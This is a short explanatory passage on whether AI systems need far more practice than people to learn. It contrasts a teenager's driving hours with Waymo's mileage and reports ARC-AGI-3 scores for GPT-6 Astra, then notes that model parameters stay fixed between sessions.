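The strongest remaining argument is that machines need far more practice than people to learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. Ordinary exams can't measure this difference, because they test what a candidate has already learned, not how much practice it took. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, since players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying things. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter for the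 developer's own system. Language models can therefore learn some new tasks from little experience. But their parameters stay fixed while they play, so a model has to start again in the next session unless developers save what it has worked out or train it further.
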